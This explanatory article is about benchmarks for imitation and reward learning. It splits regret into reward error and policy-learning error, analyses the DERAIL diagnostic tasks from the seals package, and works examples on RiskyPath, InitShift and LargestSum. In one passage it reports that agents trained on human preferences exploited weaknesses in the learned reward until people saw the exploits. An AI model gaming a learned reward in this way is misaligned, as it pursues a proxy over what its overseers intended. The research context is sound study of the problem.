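# Benchmarks that separate reward inference from policy learning in imitation and reward learning

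## Two sources of failure behind one score

Imitation learning and reward learning are branches of machine learning in which an agent learns a task from human behaviour or judgement, without a programmer fully specifying the goal. In imitation learning the agent copies an expert, while in reward learning an algorithm infers a numerical measure of success, called the reward, which the agent learns to maximise. Both suit tasks that people can recognise when done well but cannot easily specify, such as scrambling an egg. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes reward learning from human rankings as a standard step in training large language models.

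An agent that learns in this way can fail because the algorithm inferred the wrong reward, or because the agent learned a poor policy for the right one. The usual measure, how well the finished agent does the task, is low in both cases. The remedies differ because better optimisation cannot correct a wrong reward, and more human data does little for an agent that cannot yet optimise the reward it has.

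### Environment, policy, reward and return

An environment consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state after each action. The policy is the rule by which the agent chooses actions. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, writes it as $\pi(a \mid s)$, the probability of action $a$ in state $s$. After each step the agent receives a reward, which is a single number, and the return is the total reward it collects in an episode, or one run of the task. Many algorithms discount later rewards by multiplying a reward $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, with $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, so a reward of 1 per step forever adds up to 10 when $\gamma$ is 0.9. Because both the policy and the environment may involve chance, comparisons between policies use the expected return, $J(\pi)$. Reinforcement learning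 searches by trial and error for a policy with a high $J$.

The true reward defines the task, and the experimenter knows it but does not give it to the learner. The learned reward is what an algorithm infers in its place, usually as a reward model, a neural network that maps states and actions to a number. "Return" means return under the true reward unless stated otherwise. This setup is somewhat artificial, since people use reward learning when they cannot write down the true reward, but scoring a benchmark requires one. In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) train an expert on a known reward, record its behaviour, and withhold the reward from the algorithm under test.

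The learner's evidence is mostly demonstrations or preference comparisons. A demonstration is a recorded sequence of states and actions from an expert doing the task. The expert may be a person using a joystick, a hand-written controller or an agent that has already learned the task. A preference comparison is a judgement of which of two stretches of behaviour is better. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed contractors pairs of video clips one to two seconds long, and a contractor took three to five seconds to judge a typical pair.

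### What five common algorithms learn

Behavioural cloning (BC) does not infer a reward. It treats each state in the demonstrations as an input and the expert's action as the correct label, and fits a policy by ordinary supervised learning. BC policies are known to drift. A small error takes the agent to a state the expert seldom visited, where the training data contain little about what to do, so the agent makes further errors.

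Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) works backwards from behaviour to a reward that would explain it. The maximum-entropy version, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, assumes that the expert produces a trajectory $\tau$ (a whole sequence of states and actions) with probability

$$p(\tau) = \frac{\exp R(\tau)}{Z},$$

where $R(\tau)$ is the total learned reward along the trajectory and $Z$ is the sum of $\exp R$ over every trajectory possible. A trajectory worth one unit more is thus about 2.7 times as likely. The algorithm adjusts the reward until the demonstrations become as probable as it can make them, which means raising the reward along demonstrated trajectories relative to everything else the agent could have done. The product is a reward, and a policy comes only from reinforcement learning on that reward.

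Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, asked why an algorithm should learn a reward when the aim is to act like the expert. Their method, GAIL, alternates between training a classifier to tell the learner's state-action pairs from the expert's and updating the policy to make the two harder to separate. GAIL produces a policy but no reusable reward. The classifier's output serves as a reward during training, but it measures only the current difference between learner and expert. Fu and colleagues point out that once the learner matches the expert, the best possible classifier outputs 0.5 for every state and action, and so retains no information about the task.

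Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), the method of Fu and colleagues, keeps GAIL's contest between classifier and policy but gives the classifier a fixed form:

$$D(s,a,s') = \frac{\exp f(s,a,s')}{\exp f(s,a,s') + \pi(a \mid s)}.$$

The policy's action probability enters the formula directly, so the function $f$ has to capture what distinguishes good behaviour. Without further restriction, $f$ converges to the advantage, which is how much better an action is than the optimal policy's average from that state. The advantage is little more than a restatement of the expert's policy. AIRL therefore splits $f$ into a reward term $g$ and a correction, $f = g(s) + \gamma h(s') - h(s)$. Fu and colleagues prove that $g$ recovers the true reward up to a constant if transitions are deterministic and the true reward depends only on the state. These conditions are ideal, but AIRL is at least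 designed to learn a reward that someone else could use.

Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences (DRLHP), the method of Christiano and colleagues, fits a reward model to preference comparisons. It assumes that a person prefers clip 1 to clip 2 with probability

$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{\exp \sum \hat r_1}{\exp \sum \hat r_1 + \exp \sum \hat r_2},$$

where $\sum \hat r_1$ and $\sum \hat r_2$ are the learned rewards summed over the two clips. This is the Bradley–Terry model, close kin to the Elo ratings of chess players. Supervised learning then chooses the reward model whose predictions best fit the recorded judgements. Meanwhile a policy trains on the model's current output and supplies the clips for the next comparisons, so DRLHP ends with both a reward and a policy.

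### Splitting the regret

Most evaluations of a learned reward train a policy on it and examine what the policy does. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) calls this the rollout method and identifies two ways it can mislead. First, a good reward can look bad because the reinforcement-learning algorithm fails to optimise it. Second, the method can miss errors in a bad reward. For example, if a user ranks three destinations A, B, C and the algorithm infers A, C, B, the agent still goes to A and passes the test. The mistake surfaces only if A becomes unreachable and the agent heads for C, the user's last choice. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) also raise the first problem in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, and five years later Yu and colleagues still listed sensitivity to the choice of optimiser as a drawback of judging rewards by policy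 performance.

A little algebra makes the confusion precise. Let $\pi_{\text{best}}$ be the best policy under the true reward, $\pi_{\text{obtained}}$ the policy that training delivered, and $\pi_{\text{learned}}$ a policy that is optimal for the learned reward. The regret is the return of the best policy minus the return of the policy obtained, and the third policy divides it:

$$J(\pi_{\text{best}}) - J(\pi_{\text{obtained}}) = \underbrace{\big[J(\pi_{\text{best}}) - J(\pi_{\text{learned}})\big]}_{\text{reward error}} + \underbrace{\big[J(\pi_{\text{learned}}) - J(\pi_{\text{obtained}})\big]}_{\text{policy-learning error}}$$

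All three returns use the true reward. The middle return cancels, so the equality holds for any algorithm. The reward error is the loss that would remain even if the agent optimised the learned reward perfectly, and the policy-learning error is the rest of the loss.

A task with three states, start, middle and end, illustrates the terms. From the start, the agent can go to the middle, which earns 0, and then to the end, which earns 10. It can also go straight to the end, either by leaping, which earns 4, or by quitting, which earns 0. The best return is 10. Suppose an algorithm infers a reward that is correct except that it assigns 11 to the leap. The optimal policy for this reward always leaps, and its true return is 4, so the reward error is 10 − 4 = 6.

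Suppose first that the trained agent leaps in three episodes out of four and quits in the fourth. Its return is 3. The policy-learning error is 4 − 3 = 1, and the other 6 points of the regret of 7 come from the learned reward. But an agent with a perfect learned reward and a bad optimiser could behave the same way and also get a return of 3, so the score can't distinguish the two agents. The second agent's reward error would be 0 and its policy-learning error 7.

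An agent that leaps in half its episodes and goes through the middle in the other half has a true return of 7. The reward error is still 6, but the policy-learning error is 4 − 7 = −3, because the agent earns more true return than a policy that is optimal for the learned reward. The optimiser has not fully maximised the learned reward, since the agent collects 10.5 of the 11 available. More training would close that gap but lower the true return from 7 to 4. A respectable score can therefore depend on the optimiser having stopped early, and an experimenter who switches to a stronger optimiser may see the result get worse for no visible reason.

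The split can be ambiguous because $\pi_{\text{learned}}$ need not be unique. If the algorithm had credited the leap with exactly 10, leaping and going by way of the middle would both be optimal for the learned reward. Their true returns are 4 and 10, so the reward error could be anything from 0 to 6, depending on how one breaks the tie. If the learned reward is zero everywhere, every policy is optimal and the split is almost uninformative. An experimenter has to fix a convention, such as using the worst of the tied policies or the one that a named optimiser happens to find, and reward errors computed under different conventions are not comparable. BC avoids this problem because it has no learned reward and hence no middle term, so only its total regret is defined.

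The best return can also be a problem, because nobody knows it outside small tasks and experimenters substitute an expert's return. Many papers report a normalised return, on which a random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 1; Ho and Ermon plot their results this way. Regret on this scale is one minus the score if the expert is optimal, but it can be negative if the expert is not. On some of their tasks, Christiano and colleagues found that agents trained on human preferences outscored agents trained by reinforcement learning on the true reward. An agent that optimised the true reward perfectly could not be outscored, so the agents trained on it must have had policy-learning error.

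### Different numbers, same optimal policy

A tempting shortcut is to skip the policies and compare the learned reward with the true one, number by number. This goes wrong because very different rewards can have the same optimal policies. Multiplying every reward by a positive constant multiplies every return by that constant and leaves the ranking of policies alone. Potential shaping is less obvious. It assigns a number $\Phi(s)$, the potential, to each state and changes the reward to

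$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Along a trajectory, the potential of each intermediate state is added once and subtracted once, so these terms cancel. The only terms left are the potential of the initial state, which the policy cannot influence, and that of the final state, which is zero or discounted to nothing.

In the three-state task, we use $\gamma = 1$ and a potential of 20 for the middle state and 0 for the start and end states. The table lists the shaped reward alongside the others.

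| Move | True reward | True reward doubled | True reward shaped | Wrongly learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start to middle | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Middle to end | 10 | 20 | −10 | 10 |
| Leap from start to end | 4 | 8 | 4 | 11 |
| Quit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Optimal route | by the middle | by the middle | by the middle | leap |

The shaped reward gives the agent 20 for setting out and −10 for finishing, and it differs from the true reward by 20 in two places. Its reward error is still zero, because the route through the middle still totals 10 and the leap still totals 4. The wrongly learned reward differs from the true reward in only one entry, by 7, but its reward error is 6. Ranking the two by numerical closeness to the true reward would therefore favor the harmful one.

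Michaud and colleagues found a similar case in a neural network. Their agent moves on a grid and receives a reward of 1 for covering a goal block and 0 otherwise. They trained a reward model on grids with one goal, then applied it to a grid with two. The model output roughly 0 when the agent reached a goal and slightly negative values elsewhere. Although these outputs were wrong at nearly every step, a policy trained on them earned almost the same return as one trained on the true reward, presumably because reaching a goal still had the highest predicted reward.

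Rewards that differ from the true reward only by scale or shaping rank all policies in the same order, but they are not equally easy to learn from. Shaping moves reward to earlier or later steps, which can speed up or slow down the search for the optimal policy. Christiano and colleagues suggest that human feedback sometimes beat the true reward because the learned reward was better shaped. In the identity, two equivalent rewards both have zero reward error but may differ widely in policy-learning error. Preference data do carry some information about scale. The Bradley–Terry model predicts that people will choose the better of two clips 73% of the time when their rewards differ by 1, and 88% of the time when those rewards are doubled. Adding a constant to the reward at every step does not change the predictions for clips of equal length. Christiano and colleagues rescale the learned reward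 to a fixed mean and spread before training the policy on it.

### How the policy shapes its own reward

Most of the methods above learn the reward and the policy together, although the identity suggests that an algorithm infers a reward and then optimises it. The algorithm learns the reward from data that the policy generates during training, so a fault in either can cause a fault in the other.

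DRLHP shows the mechanism most plainly, because people compare clips from the current policy. *DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) describes how this can trap the agent. Midway through training, the agent reaches an excellent state for the first time. The reward model has no data there, so its prediction is more or less random, and probably lower than its prediction for some decent state it has plenty of data on. Reinforcement learning then steers the agent away from the excellent state, so people see no clips from that region and the reward model never gets the comparisons that would correct it.

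AIRL and GAIL train the classifier on the expert's data and on the learner's current behaviour, so an optimiser that stalls also narrows the classifier's training data. Maximum-entropy IRL has the same problem in a different form. The sum $Z$ runs over every possible trajectory, and in a large environment an algorithm can only estimate it from samples, which the adversarial versions draw from the policy being trained. A poor policy gives a poor estimate and hence a poor reward. The reward also affects the policy, which has to learn while the reward keeps changing. Christiano and colleagues chose their reinforcement-learning algorithms with this in mind, and the only setting they retuned was a bonus for randomness in the policy, to maintain exploration as the reward changed.

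There are good reasons to keep this entanglement. Christiano and colleagues report that collecting comparisons throughout training improved performance and stopped the agent from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward, because people could see the exploits. Fu and colleagues also consider improving the policy alongside the reward crucial to adversarial methods.

The identity shows where the loss lies at the end of training but doesn't identify its cause. An agent that explored badly may learn a wrong reward and optimise it perfectly. Its regret is then all reward error, although the remedy is better exploration. In small environments with known transitions, an experimenter can calculate $Z$ exactly and find the optimal policy for any reward, so neither sampling error nor optimisation error affects the result. In large environments, $J(\pi_{\text{learned}})$ has to come from another run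 of reinforcement learning, which can also fail.

### Which tests isolate which term

Diagnostic tasks are designed to make one of the two errors negligible. If a task has three or four states and the optimiser is sound, nearly all the regret comes from reward error. If the demonstrations make the reward plain but the control problem is hard, most of the regret should come from policy-learning error. Freire and colleagues built the first suite of such tasks for these algorithms, and also included tasks in which the demonstrations leave out something the learner needs.

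Removing hidden clues from a benchmark makes low regret better evidence of low reward error. When such clues are present, an agent can score well without inferring the reward, for instance because the length of an episode reveals the goal. Removing them does not, however, isolate either source of failure.

Changing the environment can expose reward error. The experimenter alters the transitions or the starting state and optimises the learned reward again. Copying the expert's moves is then no longer enough, so a mistake like the swapped B and C can show up. The reward error measured this way is specific to the new environment, and may be large even if the reward error in the original environment was zero.

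To estimate the middle quantity, $J(\pi_{\text{learned}})$, the experimenter freezes the reward and trains a new policy on it from scratch. The best return minus the new policy's return approximates the reward error, and the new policy's return minus the old policy's approximates the policy-learning error. The accuracy of both estimates depends on how well the second training run optimizes the frozen reward.

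Comparing reward functions directly is meant to measure reward error without training a policy, so policy-learning error cannot affect the result. The difficulty is the one in the table above, and a usable distance has to ignore differences in scale and shaping. The reward-model tests now common for language models and robots also train no policy, but they seldom have a true reward to compare with. They check whether the model ranks pairs of answers or recordings as people do. How well ranking accuracy predicts the reward error of a policy trained on that model has to be tested separately.

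## How a suite of diagnostic tasks is designed and scored

Freire and colleagues presented DERAIL in December 2020 at a workshop of NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Until then, researchers had mostly tested imitation and reward learning on benchmarks borrowed from reinforcement learning or in realistic robot simulations. Those benchmarks are slow, their results vary from run to run, and a low score can have many causes. DERAIL instead uses ten very small, unrealistic tasks, each meant to catch one kind of fault. The tasks are part of seals (Suite of Environments for Algorithms that Learn Specifications), a free software package.

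### Three rules and an analogy

Freire and colleagues compare their tasks to unit tests in software engineering. A unit test runs one function of a program on a small input with a known answer, while an end-to-end test runs the whole program as a user would. The end-to-end test is more realistic, but when it fails, the programmer has to search the whole program for the fault.

Freire and colleagues' first design rule, isolation, is that each task should test one thing, which may be a capability, such as coping with noise, or the absence of a known fault. The second, parsimony, is that tasks should be as simple as possible, so that many algorithms can run on them and experimenters can repeat runs enough times to average out chance. Simplicity also makes the suite useful during development. For example, they tried three modifications of DRLHP on it, running each 15 times per task. The third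 rule, coverage, is that the suite as a whole should test a broad range of abilities. They argue that an algorithm that passes every task can then be expected to do well on general ones. This is plausible, but they ran no experiment to check it.

The analogy with unit tests is also loose. A programmer can call a function on its own, but a DERAIL task runs the entire algorithm, including reward inference and policy learning, in a small world. The designer isolates one ability by making everything else easy, so the isolation depends on the designer's judgement of what is easy. For instance, Parabola tests continuous control, but BC does badly on it, which Freire and colleagues conjecture is due to poor generalisation to unfamiliar states, a different ability.

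### The precedent in reinforcement learning

DeepMind had already built a suite of this kind for ordinary reinforcement learning. *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Doron and colleagues, 2019) requires each experiment to target a key issue, be simple, challenge the agent, scale in difficulty, and finish within 30 minutes on a standard processor. Each experiment has fixed environments, a fixed amount of training, and a fixed analysis that produces a score between 0 and 1.

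The memory experiment by Osband and colleagues shows how a well-isolated test can reveal the cause of a failure. The agent sees a signal, either +1 or −1, at the first step of an episode, and succeeds if its action at step $N$ matches it. They varied $N$ from 1 to 100. An agent with a recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, did well up to $N = 30$ and was essentially random beyond that. Its training procedure propagated errors back through 30 steps, which explains the cutoff.

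An agent in the Behaviour Suite receives the true reward, so all its regret is policy-learning error and it is reasonable to score its behaviour. In DERAIL the algorithm also has to infer the goal, but Freire and colleagues still scored only behaviour. They also mostly dropped the Behaviour Suite's sweep over difficulty. Several DERAIL tasks have adjustable sizes, but the main results use one default size for each.

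### The tasks

| Task | Ability tested | Group in DERAIL |
|---|---|---|
| RiskyPath | Allowing for chance in the environment | Design flaws and bugs |
| EarlyTerm+ and EarlyTerm− | Freedom from a bias towards prolonging or ending episodes | Design flaws and bugs |
| NoisyObs | Picking out the relevant inputs among noise | Core capabilities |
| Branching | Exploration | Core capabilities |
| Parabola | Control with continuous actions | Core capabilities |
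| LargestSum | Scaling to inputs with many dimensions | Core capabilities |
| InitShift | Coping with a start that the expert never faced | Generalisation |
| ProcGoal | Reaching randomly placed goals from unseen positions | Generalisation |
| Sort | Learning a procedure that works on any list | Generalisation |

The three groups do not correspond to the two sources of regret. Irrelevant inputs in NoisyObs, for example, can mislead the reward model, the policy network or both. A task can therefore isolate an ability without showing whether a failure comes from the reward or the policy, so an experimenter has to argue for one or the other on each task.

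### Training and scoring

Freire and colleagues ran each algorithm 15 times on each task it could handle, with a different random seed each time and 500,000 timesteps (single actions) per run. The demonstrations came from an optimal expert, which they computed by value iteration, an exact planning method, in discrete tasks and programmed by hand in the others. Each algorithm received as many timesteps of demonstration as it had for training. On Branching, where an episode lasts 10 steps and only one route succeeds, this comes to 50,000 copies of the same demonstration. For DRLHP, they used the true reward to decide every comparison. They did not tune hyperparameters, the settings such as learning rate that a programmer chooses in advance, and left most at their defaults.

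To score a policy, they calculated its expected return exactly in tasks with discrete states and averaged 1,000 episodes in the rest. The exact calculation has no sampling noise, so any spread among the 15 scores in those tasks must come from training. They then normalised the returns and, on EarlyTerm− only, where poor policies can score below −3, clipped negative values at −1. The main result is the mean over the 15 runs, which can mislead when some runs succeed and others fail. DRLHP in particular reached expert level with some seeds and did little better than random with others, so its mean may not be close to the score of any single run.

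### Comparing codebases as well as algorithms

The suite's first results cover eleven learners from four codebases. BC and one version of GAIL came from Stable Baselines, a general reinforcement-learning library. Fu's original code provided a second version of GAIL and one of AIRL. The imitation library provided a third version of GAIL, two more of AIRL, maximum-entropy IRL, and maximum causal entropy IRL, a successor that allows for chance in the environment. Gleave's code provided two versions of DRLHP. The two AIRL versions from imitation differ in whether the learned reward depends on the state alone or on the action as well, as do the two versions of DRLHP.

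Running three versions of GAIL helps to separate the effects of the method from those of the code. The three sometimes scored very differently on the same task, which the method they share cannot explain. But such a gap does not show whether the reward or the policy is responsible, because codebases can differ in both. Gleave, Taufeeque and colleagues (2022) list Stable Baselines 2 and the original AIRL code as supporting only one optimiser, TRPO, while their own library, *imitation*, works with seven.

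Freire and colleagues also trained PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, directly on the true reward. These runs have no reward error, so any shortfall is policy-learning error. Most came close to the expert's return, so the tasks are probably not too hard to optimise in 500,000 steps. If a learner then does badly on one of them, it is reasonable to suspect its reward. On Sort, however, some PPO runs fell short of the expert, so a low score on that task is weaker evidence of a faulty reward.

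The PPO run is only a partial check on the optimiser, because policy-learning error could be small for PPO but large for the methods being tested. The versions of GAIL and AIRL that used TRPO, a different algorithm, could have failed where PPO succeeded. PPO also maximised a fixed reward, while the policies in AIRL, GAIL and DRLHP had a reward that changed during training.

### Return as the only measurement

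DERAIL's main limitation is that it never measures the learned reward. Freire and colleagues report the return of the policy each algorithm produced, but they do not compare the learned reward with the true one or train a new policy on it. The middle term of the identity, $J(\pi_{\text{learned}})$, therefore remains unknown. Readers can attribute a low return to reward error or policy-learning error only from the task's design and comparisons between algorithms.

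BC is useful for this because it doesn't infer a reward. If BC succeeds on a task and AIRL fails with the same demonstrations, the demonstrations contain enough information to act well, and the failure comes from AIRL's reward or its reinforcement learning. If PPO also succeeds on the true reward, AIRL's reward is more likely to be the cause, subject to the reservations above.

On the Sort task, DRLHP did better with a state-only reward than with one that also depended on the action, while the imitation library's AIRL did better with the action-dependent reward. Freire and colleagues point out that a state-only reward has fewer parameters and may be easier to learn, but that rewarding the correct action makes planning easier. The first effect would reduce reward error, and the second would reduce policy-learning error. Both explanations are reasonable, but comparing returns does not show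 how much each contributed.

### Ideal data and default settings

Half a million timesteps of perfect demonstration rule out scarce data and expert error as causes of failure. An algorithm can still fail on InitShift, because the expert never visits the states where the learner starts, and more demonstrations of the same kind would not help. Using this much data also means that the scores don't measure how much an algorithm needs, and it probably favours BC, which drifts less when demonstrations are plentiful. The ranking might well change with a few dozen demonstrations from a person who makes mistakes.

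Synthetic preferences involve a similar trade-off. Comparisons computed from the true reward are not affected by fatigue, inattention or disagreement between judges, so human error can't explain a failure of DRLHP. But success with these comparisons is no evidence that DRLHP would work with error-prone human ones. Synthetic preferences also leave DRLHP's exploration problem unsolved.

The decision not to tune is harder to defend. It treats the algorithms alike and saves time, but defaults that suit a simulated robot may be wrong for a world with three states, and the resulting failure would look like a flaw in the method. *Quantifying Generalisation in Imitation Learning* (Gavenski and Rodrigues, 2025), a later study, suggests how large the effect can be. BC trained on one set of five-by-five mazes reached the goal in only 2% of unseen mazes. With the same algorithm, training for ten times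 as long raised this to 34%, and a larger network brought it to 53%.

### What has happened to the suite since

The seals package is available but dormant. According to HumanCompatibleAI's *Releases* page for seals, version 0.1.1 added the diagnostic tasks, later versions added Atari games and two more small environments, and version 0.2 moved the package to Gymnasium, the standard interface for such environments, followed by a hotfix for Python 3.9. In June 2025, Ecosyste.ms, a service that tracks open-source software, listed the last code change as 19 September 2023. The project's description still lists its status as "early beta" and more categories of task as coming soon. Gymnasium has been updated since, and Gymnasium (2026) lists a version 1.3.0 from April 2026.

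Using the tasks today will probably require some maintenance. Ecosyste.ms' *HumanCompatibleAI/seals issues and pull requests* lists an open report that seals fails with version 3.1.1 of MuJoCo, a physics simulator. This affects the package's modified robot benchmarks but not the diagnostic tasks, which don't need a physics simulator. The same list includes a pull request, now closed, to give Parabola a finite action space, whereas the 2020 paper allows any real number as an action. Anyone repeating the original tests would have to check which version of Parabola is installed.

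Nobody appears to have published a rerun of the full suite with newer algorithms. The closest thing to an ongoing record is the imitation library's benchmark, from the same research group, but it uses simulated robots from the other half of seals and none of the diagnostic tasks. It covers BC, GAIL, AIRL and DAgger, a relative of BC in which the expert also labels the states that the learner visits. In each cell below, the first figure is the normalised return calculated from the raw results that Gleave and colleagues reported in 2022, and the second comes from imitation's more recent *Benchmark Summary*.

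| Algorithm | Ant | Half Cheetah | Hopper | Swimmer | Walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BC | 0.84 → 0.84 | 0.99 → 0.92 | 0.86 → 1.00 | 0.95 → 0.94 | 0.94 → 0.96 |
| DAgger | 0.97 → 0.96 | 1.19 → 1.02 | 0.19 → 1.01 | 0.97 → 0.99 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| GAIL | 0.90 → 1.00 | 0.88 → 0.96 | 1.01 → 0.94 | 0.99 → 0.85 | 0.99 → 0.96 |
| AIRL | 0.09 → 0.98 | 0.99 → 0.63 | 1.02 → 0.92 | 0.93 → 0.97 | 0.28 → 0.46 |

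In 2022 Gleave and colleagues suggested that DAgger might not suit Hopper, and noted that AIRL's original success on Ant had been on a customised version of the task. Later scores of 1.01 for DAgger on Hopper and 0.98 for AIRL on Ant make an inherent weakness unlikely in either case. Tuning may explain the higher scores, since HumanCompatibleAI's *Releases* page for imitation lists tuned hyperparameters among the improvements in version 1.0.0. But tuning can't be the only reason, because the environments also changed. The expert's raw return on Hopper, for example, went from 2,631 to roughly 200. AIRL also remains erratic. Its mean score over the five tasks is 0.79, but rises to 0.92 without the best and worst quarters of the runs.

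BC learns no reward, yet it averages 0.93 on the same tasks, so a high score for AIRL on them is weak evidence that it has inferred the right reward. Gavenski and Rodrigues found that some standard benchmarks require even less. On MountainCar, where a car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, they recorded the actions from one successful episode and replayed them blindly in 100 new ones. The average return was −104.87, which is above the −110 threshold for solving the task.

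Their mazes avoid this because the training and test layouts differ and the best action in every position is known. An experimenter can therefore see exactly where a policy goes wrong, but not whether a learned reward caused the error. *KlaskTron-IL* (2026), a benchmark built around a physical robot platform for a competitive game, comes closer to answering that question because it examines the learned signal itself, which DERAIL did not. It reports that the classifier in GAIL was interpretable but gave only a weak gradient, which means it gave little indication of how to improve the policy.

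## Tasks that expose a wrongly inferred reward

DERAIL does not measure learned rewards, but for three of its tasks one can derive which rewards would explain the expert's behaviour and how a perfect optimiser would act on them. RiskyPath requires an algorithm to account for chance, InitShift requires it to act in states the expert never visited, and LargestSum requires a reward that depends on the action.

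### RiskyPath

RiskyPath has four states: a start, a waypoint, a goal and a trap. The agent can't leave the goal or the trap, and the reward is 1 for each step in the goal and −100 for each step in the trap. From the start, the safe action leads to the waypoint, where the agent can stay or go on to the goal. The risky action leads straight to the goal or the trap with equal probability. Episodes have a horizon of five, and the table sums the reward over five visited states. Its last column applies the maximum-entropy formula to these three paths alone, weighting each by the exponential of its return.

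| Path | True return | exp(return) | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe: start, waypoint, then goal three times | 3 | 20.1 | 27% |
| Risky and lucky: start, then goal four times | 4 | 54.6 | 73% |
| Risky and unlucky: start, then trap four times | −400 | almost 0 | almost 0% |

The risky action earns (4 − 400)/2 = −198 on average, so any sensible expert takes the safe path. But the formula predicts that an expert with this reward usually reaches the goal by the risky route, because it treats the lucky path as a choice even though the expert can't control the outcome of the risky action. A refinement multiplies each path's weight by the probability of the chance events on it, but still gives the lucky path a probability of 58%.

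Maximum causal entropy IRL applies the exponential to actions instead of whole trajectories. An action's probability is proportional to the exponential of its expected return, plus a small bonus for randomness in later choices. Once the maximum-entropy formula includes the probabilities of chance events, the two methods differ in whether they average before or after taking the exponential:

$$\text{maximum entropy: } \log\left(\tfrac12 e^{4} + \tfrac12 e^{-400}\right) \approx 3.3, \qquad \text{causal entropy: } \tfrac12 (4) + \tfrac12(-400) = -198.$$

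The safe path is worth about 3 under both. Maximum entropy therefore slightly favours the gamble, while causal entropy practically rules it out.

Maximum-entropy IRL failed on this task, as Freire and colleagues predicted, while maximum causal entropy IRL did well. Both implementations came from the same library and learned from the same optimal expert, so the most likely cause is the difference in how the two methods treat chance. The other algorithms avoided the problem. Freire and colleagues attribute this to those algorithms evaluating state-action pairs individually.

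The failure is easiest to see when the learned reward depends only on the state. The expert always takes the safe path, so the algorithm has to find rewards that make this path probable. Under maximum entropy, a very low reward for the trap makes the unlucky path improbable but doesn't make the lucky one less likely. The lucky path differs from the safe path only in visiting the goal where the safe path visits the waypoint, so the waypoint would need a higher reward than the goal. But the expert also leaves the waypoint as soon as it can, which implies the opposite. No state-only reward explains both choices, and the best fit gives the safe path a probability of only about 26%, compared with 46% for the lucky path. This conflict doesn't arise under causal entropy, because a very low reward for the trap makes the risky action itself unattractive.

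Yet the best fit under maximum entropy is a usable reward. It ranks the goal above the waypoint and the trap below both, and a planner that averaged over random outcomes would use it to choose the safe path. A policy computed from the trajectory formula would take the risky path with either this reward or the true one. A low return on RiskyPath is therefore good evidence of a faulty assumption about how rewards produce behaviour, but it does not prove that the learned reward was wrong. An implementation that only approximates the formula could also have learned a worse reward. Optimising the learned reward with a standard planner would show whether the reward or the policy computation was at fault.

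The paper describes the rewards learned by both entropy methods as dependent on state and action in its account of the experiments, but as state-only in its notes on InitShift. The failure on RiskyPath suggests that the notes are correct, since a reward that depended on the action could have penalised the risky action at the start.

The second discrepancy is in where the risky action leads. The main text and Freire and colleagues' diagram send it to the goal or the trap, but the appendix sends it to the waypoint or the goal. The appendix is probably misprinted, because under its rule nothing leads to the trap and the risky action earns 3.5 on average against 3 for the safe one, which contradicts the paper's statement that the safe path is best. The seals package's documentation, *Diagnostic Tasks*, lists the task's identifier but not its transitions, so these need to be checked in the installed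 code before running the task.

### InitShift

InitShift is a tree in which the agent moves left (action 0) or right (action 1) until it reaches one of four leaves. From left to right, the leaves give rewards of +1, −1, −1 and +2. The expert starts at the root and moves right twice to collect the +2. The learner starts on the left branch, one move from the first two leaves, so it should go left for +1.

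The demonstrations contain nothing about this choice. Each demonstration episode has two moves, both action 1, so half a million timesteps contain the same pair of moves 250,000 times. An algorithm that learns a state-action reward from them tends to assign high reward to action 1 wherever it occurs, but on the left branch action 1 leads to −1. Freire and colleagues give this explanation for their finding that such algorithms did worse than a random policy, whose average return is 0.

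In GAIL and AIRL, the classifier makes the problem worse. The expert never visits the left branch, so the classifier can distinguish the learner there by its state alone, and this gives the learner no reward for going left. BC infers no reward, but its training data contain only one label, so it is also likely to predict action 1 everywhere.

For an agent that always goes right, the regret is 1 − (−1) = 2. If the learned reward favours action 1, going right is optimal under that reward, so the reward error is 2 and the policy-learning error is 0. A better optimiser cannot raise the return, while a worse one that left the policy random would raise it from −1 to 0, giving a policy-learning error of −1.

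The state-only learners scored close to random. These were one version of AIRL and, according to the notes on this task, both entropy methods. A state-only reward cannot favour action 1 itself, and the expert never reaches either of the learner's leaves, so the demonstrations give no reason to rank one leaf above the other. Freire and colleagues explain that the entropy methods' score depends on the reward's random initial values. An average near 0 may therefore include both good and bad runs, and does not mean that the agent acted randomly in each one.

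The state-action learners did worse than random because the reward they inferred happened to be wrong for the tree that Freire and colleagues chose, so the result doesn't show that state-only rewards are better here. If the designer swapped the learner's two leaves, so that going right earned +1, the expert would behave exactly as before, and an algorithm that credits action 1 would get a perfect score. An agent that goes left with probability $p$ has an expected return of $2p - 1$ in the original tree and $1 - 2p$ in the swapped one, and these add up to zero. Since the demonstrations are identical in both trees, no algorithm that relies on them alone can beat a random policy in both.

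DRLHP was the only reward or imitation learner that succeeded. It learns from comparisons of trajectories that the learner generates, and these end at the two leaves. In principle, one correct comparison between them is enough to show that left is better. The advantage comes from where the data were collected as well as from the use of preferences, because comparisons limited to the expert's branch would have been as uninformative as the demonstrations. A demonstration that started on the left branch would also have solved the problem.

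### LargestSum

In LargestSum, the agent sees 50 numbers drawn at random between 0 and 1 and takes a single action to indicate whether the first 25 or the last 25 have the larger sum. The reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, so a random policy earns 0.5 on average. The main text and the appendix assign the two actions to opposite halves, but the task is equally hard either way.

A state-only reward cannot express this task. The numbers are the same whichever action the agent takes, and the episode then ends, so no later state depends on whether the answer was right. Both actions therefore receive the same learned reward, so every policy is optimal for it, including one that is always wrong. The reward error is 0.5 if the agent breaks ties at random and 1 under the convention of using the worst tied policy. More data or training cannot change this. As expected, the state-only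 versions of AIRL and DRLHP did poorly. The guarantee that AIRL can recover the true reward does not apply here, because it requires the true reward to depend only on the state.

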